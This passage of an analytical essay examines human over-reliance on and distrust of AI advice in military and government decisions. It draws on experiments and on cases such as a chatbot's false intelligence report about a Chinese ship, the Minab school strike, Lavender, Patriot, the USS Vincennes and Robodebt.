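If the machine is right only 70 percent of the time, the order reverses, and A scores 85.3 percent while B scores 80.6. The two officers do equally well when the machine is right about 82 percent of the time. If an army told B to be more sceptical, his results would improve with the worse machine but suffer with the better one.

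| | With a 90% machine | With a 70% machine |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Machine alone | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Officer A (accepts 55% of correct advice, rejects 90% of wrong) | 89.1% | 85.3% |
| Officer B (accepts 90%, rejects 50%) | 92.2% | 80.6% |
| Officer C (accepts 80%, rejects 80%) | 92.8% | 86.4% |

Officers A and B differ mainly in how readily they defer to the machine. Officer C is better at telling good advice from bad, and does better than both of them with either machine. This ability is called calibrated reliance, and an officer can't acquire it just by raising or lowering their trust in all of the machine's advice.

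With the better machine, A does slightly worse than the machine would have done alone. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites research in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This finding supports Hill and Gerras's doubts about adding a person to every process.

The example assumes the officer and the machine make unrelated mistakes. If the 90 percent machine fails only on aircraft the officer also gets wrong, perhaps because both rely on the same blurred picture, A's score falls to 85.5 percent and B's to 89. The example also counts all mistakes equally. A commander who thinks shooting down a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad as letting a hostile one through would have to weight the mistakes accordingly, and might then prefer a different officer.

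### Why people lean on machines

Checking takes effort, and relying on a machine is a way to avoid it. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the human brain is commonly described as a "cognitive miser" that simplifies decisions whenever it can. To check a label on the airfield picture, the analyst may have to find yesterday's image, compare the shadows and call a colleague. Skipping this is sensible when the label is nearly always right and a mistake would do little harm, but much less so when somebody is about to bomb the vehicle.

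Time pressure makes checking harder still. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, describes Wharton School research on people who used an AI assistant. When the assistant was wrong, they still followed it about three-quarters of the time, and they felt more confident in their answers even after it had misled them. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a faulty assistant. For someone who would follow wrong advice 75 times in 100 without a limit, tripling the odds from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1 would raise that to 90 times in 100.

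People also become less vigilant when a system has a good record. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera reporting that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still produce better results. If a system is wrong 10 times in 100 and its user catches half of the mistakes, five remain, whereas a system that is wrong once in 100 leaves only one mistake even if its user never checks. But an opponent who learned how to cause that mistake could do so repeatedly before anyone noticed.

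An undergraduate thesis tested the effect of an AI's good record in a nuclear crisis. In the experiment, 113 people went through five invented confrontations between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had less than two minutes to estimate the risk of an attack and decide whether to strike first. Everyone saw 25 warning indicators. Some also saw a risk assessment, based on the same indicators, that they believed came from an AI. In the last crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

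Among people whose AI had been reliable in the four earlier crises, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those without an AI and 9.1 percent of those who had earlier seen the AI make one obvious mistake. These percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44 (calculated from the totals), so the difference depends on a few decisions. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group got the same advice from a human.

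The people who launched accepted both the AI's prediction and its recommendation to strike, so they may have let the AI make the judgment as well as the estimate.

In the thesis, two early language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also played the human part, ten times each in each condition. Without an AI's advice, neither model launched in the last crisis. With advice from the AI that had been reliable, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. Newer models may behave differently, but a government shouldn't assume that one language model will catch another's mistakes.

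### Blame, wording and wounded trust

The wish to avoid sole responsibility for a mistake can lead people to accept a system's advice. If an officer rejects the advice and a strike goes wrong, he alone is responsible, but if he accepts it, he can share the blame with the software and whoever approved its use. Dobos and colleagues call this "moral buffering" and describe it as an often unconscious way to avoid guilt or shame.

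Fear of blame can also produce algorithm aversion. According to Kahn and colleagues, psychologists have consistently found that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An officer who expects an inquiry into every strike, but none into the targets he lets go, may therefore find reasons to distrust a recommendation to fire. Whether he trusts or distrusts it will depend a good deal on what his superiors have punished before.

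The way advice is presented also affects how much people rely on it. In the aircraft experiments described below, researchers told some participants that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that testing was still going on. Participants generally changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been tested, although the advice was equally accurate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues also warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. An analyst who reads three fluent paragraphs about why a vehicle must be a launcher may feel that she has checked the evidence when she has only read an argument for one conclusion.

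*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions that people distrust an AI more after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. In the nuclear experiment, this distrust helped because the next alarm was false. If that alarm had been real, the same reaction would have been algorithm aversion.

### Ten aircraft and nine thousand people

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They taught participants to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants identified ten more aircraft, some of them partly hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then saw an identification attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether this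 advice was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On their account, complete beginners are averse to algorithms, people with a little knowledge trust them too much, and experienced people strike a balance.

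The switching rates alone can't support all of these conclusions, because a switch can either correct a mistake or abandon a right answer. The beginners' 20 percent rate is supposed to show aversion, but the experienced group switched even less and is supposed to be well calibrated. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in practice. As their AI background increased, corrections rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent of the switches that either corrected or introduced a mistake. But few participants were real experts, with only 25 answering both knowledge questions correctly.

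In the experiment, whether participants favored human or AI advice depended on how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers most often for a human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when testing was incomplete. Skill also mattered, as participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right.

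Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to listen to a system that has been extensively tested. But the advice was right only about half the time, and participants couldn't have known that. A person who believed what she was told about the system and switched to a wrong answer trusted it more than its accuracy justified, though her trust may have been reasonable given that description.

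### How often the cadets followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were at most 25 years old. Their main comparison covers only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. They report that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the survey group in 9.0 percent, while algorithm aversion occurred in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the survey group's. They conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

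These percentages probably include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues say they selected cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but there are too many trials for that. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so one would expect 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 trials, which is nearly all of them.

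About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, should have contained wrong advice. The cadets followed it 20 times, or about 8 percent of the time. The public followed it in 143 of about 796 such trials, or 18 percent. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, restricted to trials with wrong advice, gives almost the same rates, 8.3 and 18.2 percent. So the cadets still did much better than the public, but both groups followed wrong advice about twice as often as the headline figures suggest.

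The correction matters more for aversion. The cadets' 44.4 percent represents 229 trials. If about 258 trials contained correct advice, the cadets would have rejected it nearly nine times out of ten. This is hard to believe of people who got 77 percent of their practice rounds right. Much more likely, most of them had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but the counts also seem to include people whom the AI never contradicted, which would be a bigger problem. The experiment therefore doesn't show that aversion was more common than automation bias, or that the two groups were equally averse.

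It is also unclear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. They knew more about AI and were much better at the task than the public, who got 52 percent of practice rounds right. They also took part three years later, when far more people had used a chatbot. The cadets still resisted wrong advice better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this but say they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, so those who did may have been unusually interested.

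The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Neither the adviser's testing status nor its type made a significant difference for the young public sample. Testing status was the right kind of information for the cadets to respond to, even though it didn't predict whether the advice was correct in this experiment.

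### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that recreated the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system. The abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces on his blog (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

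In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a decision-support system, but more detailed information closed the gap. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

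The comparison with human officers directly tests whether people give a machine extra authority. In this experiment, they gave it less. But a difference in approval rates doesn't show which group approved the right strikes. If participants trusted the human officers too much, their caution towards the machine may have been wise. They could also have approved too many strikes from both sources, even though they approved fewer of the machine's.

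The result may not contradict the early reports that Lavender's operators approved targets within seconds, because the conditions were so different. People in an experiment know that researchers are studying their decisions, and they don't have a long queue of real targets or months of experience with the system. Automation bias could develop in operational use even if it was absent from the experiment.

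Shereshevsky also argues that AI could increase destruction even without automation bias. The laws of war allow armies to attack lawful targets but don't oblige them to. Until now, armies have spared many targets partly because they lacked the capacity to find and strike them all. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. An officer might assess each of those 50 correctly and still take part in a campaign far more destructive than any the officer would have planned.

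A person's existing desires may also affect which advice he follows. In a comment under Schneier's post, a reader of the Israeli study reports that men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who study public-sector decisions, use "selective adherence" for a related problem, in which people follow an algorithm's advice only in some cases. An official who accepts a risk score only when it confirms her suspicions might agree with the machine at a moderate rate. Her reliance would still be badly calibrated, because it would depend on her suspicions instead of the score's accuracy.

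### Labels that made no difference

Dobos and colleagues found no evidence of either automation bias or algorithm aversion in a 2024 study of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees were asked to use a remote weapon to protect a patrol. They watched films of about 20 seconds each and clicked a mouse to fire. In half the scenarios, a stranger came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera, and in the other half a stranger walked past with a gun or a phone. Some films had labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The rules allowed the trainees to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

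In the cabin films, trainees made the right decision less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and some shot a person who posed no threat. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a significant difference, though a correct label might have prevented this mistake.

The study had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a real effect. In the films with the gun or phone, the stranger's sex significantly affected how often trainees decided correctly, and the results can't rule out an equally large effect of the labels. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels might be wrong. Half the labels in the set of scenarios were wrong, so it made sense to ignore them. Dobos and colleagues suspect that people might mistakenly ignore even a system that was right 95 percent of the time, because they are used to trusting their own eyes.

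### Why the results differ

The cadets followed about 8 percent of wrong advice, while the users in the Wharton research followed about 75 percent. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the cadets' rate probably includes some cases where the wrong advice matched their own wrong first answer. But differences in counting methods can't explain most of such a large gap.

Visible evidence probably explains part of it. The cadets could compare the aircraft's wings with a guide, and the Australian trainees could look at the stranger's hands. Someone who asks an AI assistant a difficult question often has no such evidence to check. A cabinet usually doesn't either, because ministers can't see a neighbour's intentions and rarely examine the raw intelligence.

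The timing of advice may also affect how much people defer to it. Cadets answered before they saw the advice, and people tend to defend an answer they have already given. In the nuclear experiment, participants saw the indicators and the AI's assessment before they decided anything. If this difference affected their decisions, a staff could change how much it defers to the same software by changing when officers see its output.

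The effect of time limits is less simple than the Wharton result suggests. Cadets had only seconds to identify each aircraft and still resisted most wrong advice, perhaps because the task was simple enough to finish in that time. A time limit is likely to do more harm when it prevents people from checking anything. Half an hour is plenty for comparing two wing shapes but very little for deciding whether 12 intelligence reports come from the same unreliable source.

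Studies differ on whether higher stakes make people more cautious about algorithms. The Israeli study suggests they do, but in the nuclear experiment almost a third of the people with a reliable AI launched an imaginary nuclear strike on its advice. One possible explanation is that the effect of high stakes depends on which mistake people fear more. In the Israeli scenarios, high collateral damage was a reason not to strike. In a nuclear warning scenario, people can also imagine losing a city by waiting, so caution might lead them to accept the alarm. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and imaginary deaths may not have frightened participants much in either study.

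The machine's reputation also differed. The Australian trainees had heard that labels could be wrong, while some participants in the nuclear experiment had seen their AI succeed four times in a row. Both groups were responding to information they had about the machine, so their results don't measure a fixed human tendency to trust or distrust AI.

### Ministers, staffs and years of use

None of these experiments tested ministers or generals. In the closest study, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people assess invented systems whose features vary, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was highly precise, remained under some human control and was subject to international oversight. They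 tried to balance harm to civilians and soldiers against the mission's success.

Lushenko sees this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. It does show that these officers have considered views on which AI deserves trust. But he measured attitudes, and a tired officer who endorses human control in a questionnaire might still approve a list of targets without reading it. Officers' attitudes may also have changed since 2023, when few of them could have worked with a language model on a classified network.

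Groups usually make strategic decisions, but all these experiments studied individuals. A group might catch more mistakes, because only one adviser needs to notice that the AI has misread the neighbour's exercise. Or that adviser might keep quiet because the minister and everyone else at the table already agree with the software's assessment. Lushenko adds that people sometimes trust AI because they see others using it, and that leaders set the norms for their subordinates. Kahn and colleagues suggest running experiments on teams. They also warn that if an organisation's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation can over-rely on it even though each officer is only following orders.

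Experiments lasting minutes also can't show what happens over years. Long use might teach officers where a system fails, or convince them that it can't. Dobos and colleagues describe a fear of "moral deskilling", meaning that people who leave ethical decisions to software may lose the ability to make them. An early-warning officer may also serve a whole career without a real attack, so his system could go all that time without a false alarm and still fail to detect an attack when one came.

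In the aircraft and Australian experiments, the advice was only a short label or identification, whereas a language model can give reasons, answer objections and adapt its case to the person it is talking to. It may also change its answer when the officer disagrees, and she may then mistake its agreement for independent support of her view. The familiar tests would miss this error because they only measure whether people change their answers to match the machine's.

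Such tests also wouldn't work for every kind of advice. Researchers can score a model's forecast that the neighbour will attack within 30 days, and then calculate whether officials trusted it too much. They can't do the same with its advice that a quick peace is worth more than a lost province, because no outcome would prove that advice right or wrong.

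## How AI errors pass through institutions

The experiments on automation bias put one person in front of one machine, but in an army or a ministry, most people who act on a machine's output never see the machine. An analyst reads the output, a colleague summarises the analyst's report, and a commander acts on the summary. All three may place reasonable trust in the previous step, and the organisation can still act on a mistake because each assumes somebody else has checked.

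One person's bias and an organisation's failure can occur separately. An analyst who accepts everything a chatbot writes does little harm if her editor always checks her work against the evidence. But a commander who has never used a chatbot, and would distrust one, may send out troops because of a chatbot's answer if it reaches him as an ordinary intelligence report.

### How a caveat disappears

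Suppose a chatbot reads a ship's manifest and writes that some metal parts "may be consistent with" centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A specialist would put the chance at 30 percent. The analyst writes "probable centrifuge components" in a report, the morning briefing includes "a ship carrying centrifuge components", and the commander hears that there are centrifuges at sea. The doubt disappears without anyone lying, because each writer shortens the text for a busier reader and the words that express doubt are the easiest to cut.

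Suppose also that boarding an innocent ship does 30 units of harm and letting a guilty one pass does 20. By the same reasoning as in the border crisis, boarding makes sense only if the chance of guilt is above 60 percent. At 30 percent, the expected harm is 21 from boarding and 6 from letting the ship pass. If the commander takes the briefing to mean 95 percent, he expects 1.5 from boarding and 19 from letting it pass, so he should board. His reasoning is sound either way, but the people who shortened the text have changed his decision without knowing it.

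Readers can also mistake copies of a report for independent confirmation. Say an officer starts with a 20 percent suspicion and thinks a report is three times as likely to appear if the suspicion is true as if it is false. One report should raise his estimate to about 43 percent, and two independent reports should raise it to about 69 percent. If the second report is a rewrite of the first, his estimate should stay at about 43 percent.

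These errors can also happen without AI. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrote a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and a public version of it. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version left out phrases such as "we judge" and some agencies' dissent, which made assessments read like facts.

Language models make the process faster and harder to notice. They can turn rough notes into a finished report in seconds, and readers can't tell from the fluent result how little work went into it. Readers who doubt a colleague's report can ask her how she knows, but if they ask the model, they get new text that may not describe how it reached its first answer.

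### The Chinese ship

As Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, the American military nearly acted on such a document during the war with Iran. According to outlets that summarised their story, events in the spring of 2026 went as follows:

1. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
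2. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about it. Using public information and secret signals intelligence, the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated across the military.
4. US forces moved to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board, and aircraft were already in the air.
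5. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and discovered the chatbot's part in it.

The analyst may have shown automation bias, but the personnel who prepared to board the ship did not. They trusted the intelligence service and had no reason to think a machine was involved. Experienced readers take a standard format as a sign that someone has followed the usual procedures, but in this case AI had produced both the format and the finding. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has said which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew the interpretation was wrong.

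It is also unclear whether the chatbot gave any caveat. If it didn't, the missing information was that a chatbot had made the identification, which would have been the most useful warning for everyone who received it later.

The account relies entirely on unnamed sources. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* lists four sources for the attempt to intercept the ship and two each for the boarding party and the aircraft. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii commented. The most quoted remark, that the report "almost started a war", is one person's opinion, and the boarding might instead have ended with an apology to Beijing.

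The summaries also differ in how they describe the chatbot's use of secret intercepts. The Indian Express reports that the analyst fed them to the chatbot, while Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts in government holdings. If the chatbot could search those holdings by itself, it was probably an internal system with access to secrets, but the analyst could have pasted intercepts into almost any chatbot.

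The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with finding the mistake, but other outlets mention only "officials", and none explains why they checked. If someone always reviews the evidence before a boarding, the procedure worked, though alarmingly late. But if the mistake was found only because one officer happened to be curious, the next false report might get through.

One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Others said that different parts of government check AI output by different standards and that the tools put analysts under pressure to publish faster. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that they also told CNN younger analysts trust the tools more readily. These are impressions from people who may dislike the new tools, but they are consistent with the experimental finding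 that time pressure makes people more likely to follow faulty AI advice.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Some other counts exceed 170.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which other outlets credit to Bloomberg, is the fullest account of the causes. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and describes many small failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

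The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International that dates a wall between the school and the compound to between 2013 and 2016. It also cites a Reuters investigation that found the school had its own website. American records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to the Los Angeles Times, one analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The caveat therefore never reached the site's targeting record, even though nobody had edited it out.

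The site then went into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it among the targets for the first day. On this account, people had already labelled it as military in their records. The published reporting doesn't show that AI first identified the school as a target, or that AI decided to attack it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also makes the second point, while noting a March report in The Washington Post, about the campaign as a whole, that Maven was generating and prioritising targets.

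Former officials quoted by Semafor blamed "humans—not AI", because people had maintained the old data. People also decided how much to rely on the software that used it. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

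The staff's belief and the company's statement may both be sincere, but together they leave a gap in checking. The staff could take the absence of a warning as reassurance, although it isn't clear why they expected one. This resembles an analyst's error of omission, except that it came from a misunderstanding about who was supposed to check. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work says they have already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the earlier version did less of this checking, but it doesn't prove that the new functions would have saved the school. They can find a contradiction only if both pieces of information are in a system they can read.

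The pace of the campaign also left less time for questions. Staff using Maven could prepare lists of proposed targets in minutes, which had taken hours in past conflicts. Spending half an hour looking for signs of civilian life at each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken one person 500 hours, or about 62 eight-hour days. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the Minab site. It is unclear whether a review would have raised questions.

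An older case makes it harder to blame AI for all of this. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer who doubted the target had raised questions by telephone, but the strike went ahead. Outdated records and doubts that don't reach the right people can evidently cause a disaster without Maven. In Minab, AI may have changed how many records a staff could act on in a day and how much the staff thought the system was checking for them.

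The Pentagon has published no findings that could settle this. Its investigation began in March, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report of delays to a related intelligence review. According to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. A Russian-language news report of 22 November, drawing on The Atlantic, still described the causes as undisclosed. The UN mission had already concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence".

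According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but that doesn't establish whether the person had any way of learning about the school.

### A score that becomes a list

Most accounts of Israel's Lavender system go back to an article by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said the army had approved this use after checking a sample of several hundred cases, in which the system was right about 90 percent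 of the time.

A list of targets removes uncertainty without any editor having to notice. If the threshold is 70, people rated 71 and 99 both go on the list, and an officer who sees only the names can't tell which is the doubtful case. At the reported error rate, 37,000 names would include 3,700 mistakes. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so this figure isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths. The error rate also comes from the officers' description of a check that nobody outside the army has seen.

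The Israeli army denied the main claims. It told The Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Part of this dispute may be about words, since a database that ranks people could also be called a predictive system. The more serious dispute is over whether analysts actually made the independent examinations, and outsiders have no records to check this.

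Even a careful check may matter less than the threshold, which commanders had set beforehand, according to later reporting. An operator might spend an hour on a name and still approve a weak case if the threshold allowed it.

### Two air defence crews

Two older cases show why an army can't solve the problem by telling its people to trust machines less. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

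A British inquiry attributed much of the Tornado case to factors other than the operators' acceptance of a wrong label. Engineers had programmed the computer with broad criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, instead of only those Iraq might have had. The jet's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider picture that could have corrected the label. In 2005, the US Defense Science Board also reported that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software.

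The Board also pointed out that real attacks were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot defended. If a system recognised every real missile and mistook only one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so 82 percent of its alarms would be false. A crew that knew only that the system was "99.9 percent accurate" with aircraft would be unlikely to expect most of its alarms to be false.

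In July 1988, crew members on the USS Vincennes misreported correct data from the ship's Aegis combat system. The American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Aegis recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter and a military signal. After about seven minutes, the captain fired, killing all 290 people on board the airliner.

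The Navy's investigators attributed this to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort data to fit what they expect. The crew had been expecting an attack. The system also made the correct data hard to use, because it showed altitude as a number and operators had to compare readings themselves to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The captain wasn't looking at the raw data and mostly heard what his crew called out, so he was told the wrong altitude even though the computer had the right one.

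There was good evidence that Navy crews should trust Aegis more and that Army crews should trust Patriot less, but neither change would have addressed how information reached the person who had to decide whether to fire.

### One false alarm and one false belief

The best-known successful check took place in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983. The Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines.

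Petrov couldn't have launched Soviet missiles himself, but he could decide how to describe the alarm to people who had no access to the system. By calling it a malfunction, he added a caveat at the point where most chains of reports begin to lose them. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radar didn't confirm the launches either, although it could only have done so some minutes later. His knowledge as an engineer gave him good reasons for doubt, but he said he had been far from certain. Much of the story comes from interviews he gave years afterwards, when he knew how it had ended.

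At the same time, the Soviet state was running a warning programme, RYAN, that worked in nearly the opposite way. Yuri Andropov had started it in 1981, while head of the KGB, to detect Western preparations for a nuclear attack. Moscow gave its officers stationed abroad lists of signs to watch for, such as lights on late at night in defence ministries and blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and the steady reports made Moscow more worried.

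According to a 1990 review for the US president's intelligence advisory board, the programme also used a KGB computer model that combined some 40,000 weighted factors into a score for Soviet strength, with the United States fixed at 100. Its users considered the Soviet Union safe above 60, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. A single score like this hides many judgments about what counts as strength. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were, and Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Western writers have exaggerated the danger of war in those months.

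If Gordievsky was right, the officers in London had no automation bias. They doubted the theory behind the indicators but still supplied evidence for it, because reporting dark windows would have made them seem lazy or naive. The same thing could easily happen today if a system counted reports of suspicious activity and managers rewarded analysts for feeding it. Anyone checking whether such a system works would have to ask what the analysts chose not to report.

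### Debts that people had to disprove

Cases from civil government are better documented because courts and parliaments could demand the records. Neither case below involved a language model, and the Australian one involved only simple arithmetic.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other half. Her average is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden income during the 13 fortnights when she was unemployed.

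Officials had long used such mismatches as a reason to investigate further. Under Robodebt, they treated this uncertain evidence as proof of a debt unless the person could show otherwise, which sometimes required payslips from years before. The government unlawfully claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 430,000 people.

The loss of one caveat is unusually well recorded. In 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law. The royal commission that investigated the scheme found in 2023 that the proposal sent to cabinet ministers didn't mention this problem. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal also told the department in individual cases that the averaging didn't fit the law. The department accepted those decisions without publishing or appealing them, and kept sending debt notices to everyone else. The tribunal helped the people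 who appealed to it, but there was no process for applying its findings to the whole scheme.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of abusing childcare benefits. From 2013, it scored applications for risk with a model trained on past cases, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk, and that reviewers received no explanation of a score. Without knowing why an application had scored high, they found it difficult to clear it.

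The model was only partly to blame for the affair. Many of the best-known victims had come under suspicion because human fraud teams treated all the clients of a childcare agency as suspects. The authority then read the law so strictly that it demanded repayment of a whole year's benefits over small mistakes, such as a missing signature, and the highest administrative court upheld this reading for years. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote a memorandum advising it to compensate one group of parents, but the memorandum had no effect at the time. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

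Both affairs lasted for years, whereas the false report on the Chinese ship apparently lasted long enough for aircraft to be launched. The welfare administrations had plenty of time for checks, but the people with doubts had no superior who wanted to hear them, because both schemes were meant to recover money and seemed to be doing so.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Machine output | What people did | Which check failed or worked |
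|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 (unnamed sources) | False identification of the cargo, then a standard report | Prepared to board | Any early check failed; a late look at the evidence worked |
| Minab, 2026 (official findings unpublished) | Recommendation based on an old classification | Attacked a school | The 2019 note never reached the targeting database |
| Lavender, from 2023 (disputed) | Ratings of people as suspected militants | Reportedly approved some names in seconds | Disputed: the army says analysts examined every target |
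| Patriot, 2003 | Friendly jets classified as missiles | Fired | Identification signals and links to other units failed |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Correct data on a climbing airliner | Reported a descending fighter and fired | Nobody compared the spoken reports with the data |
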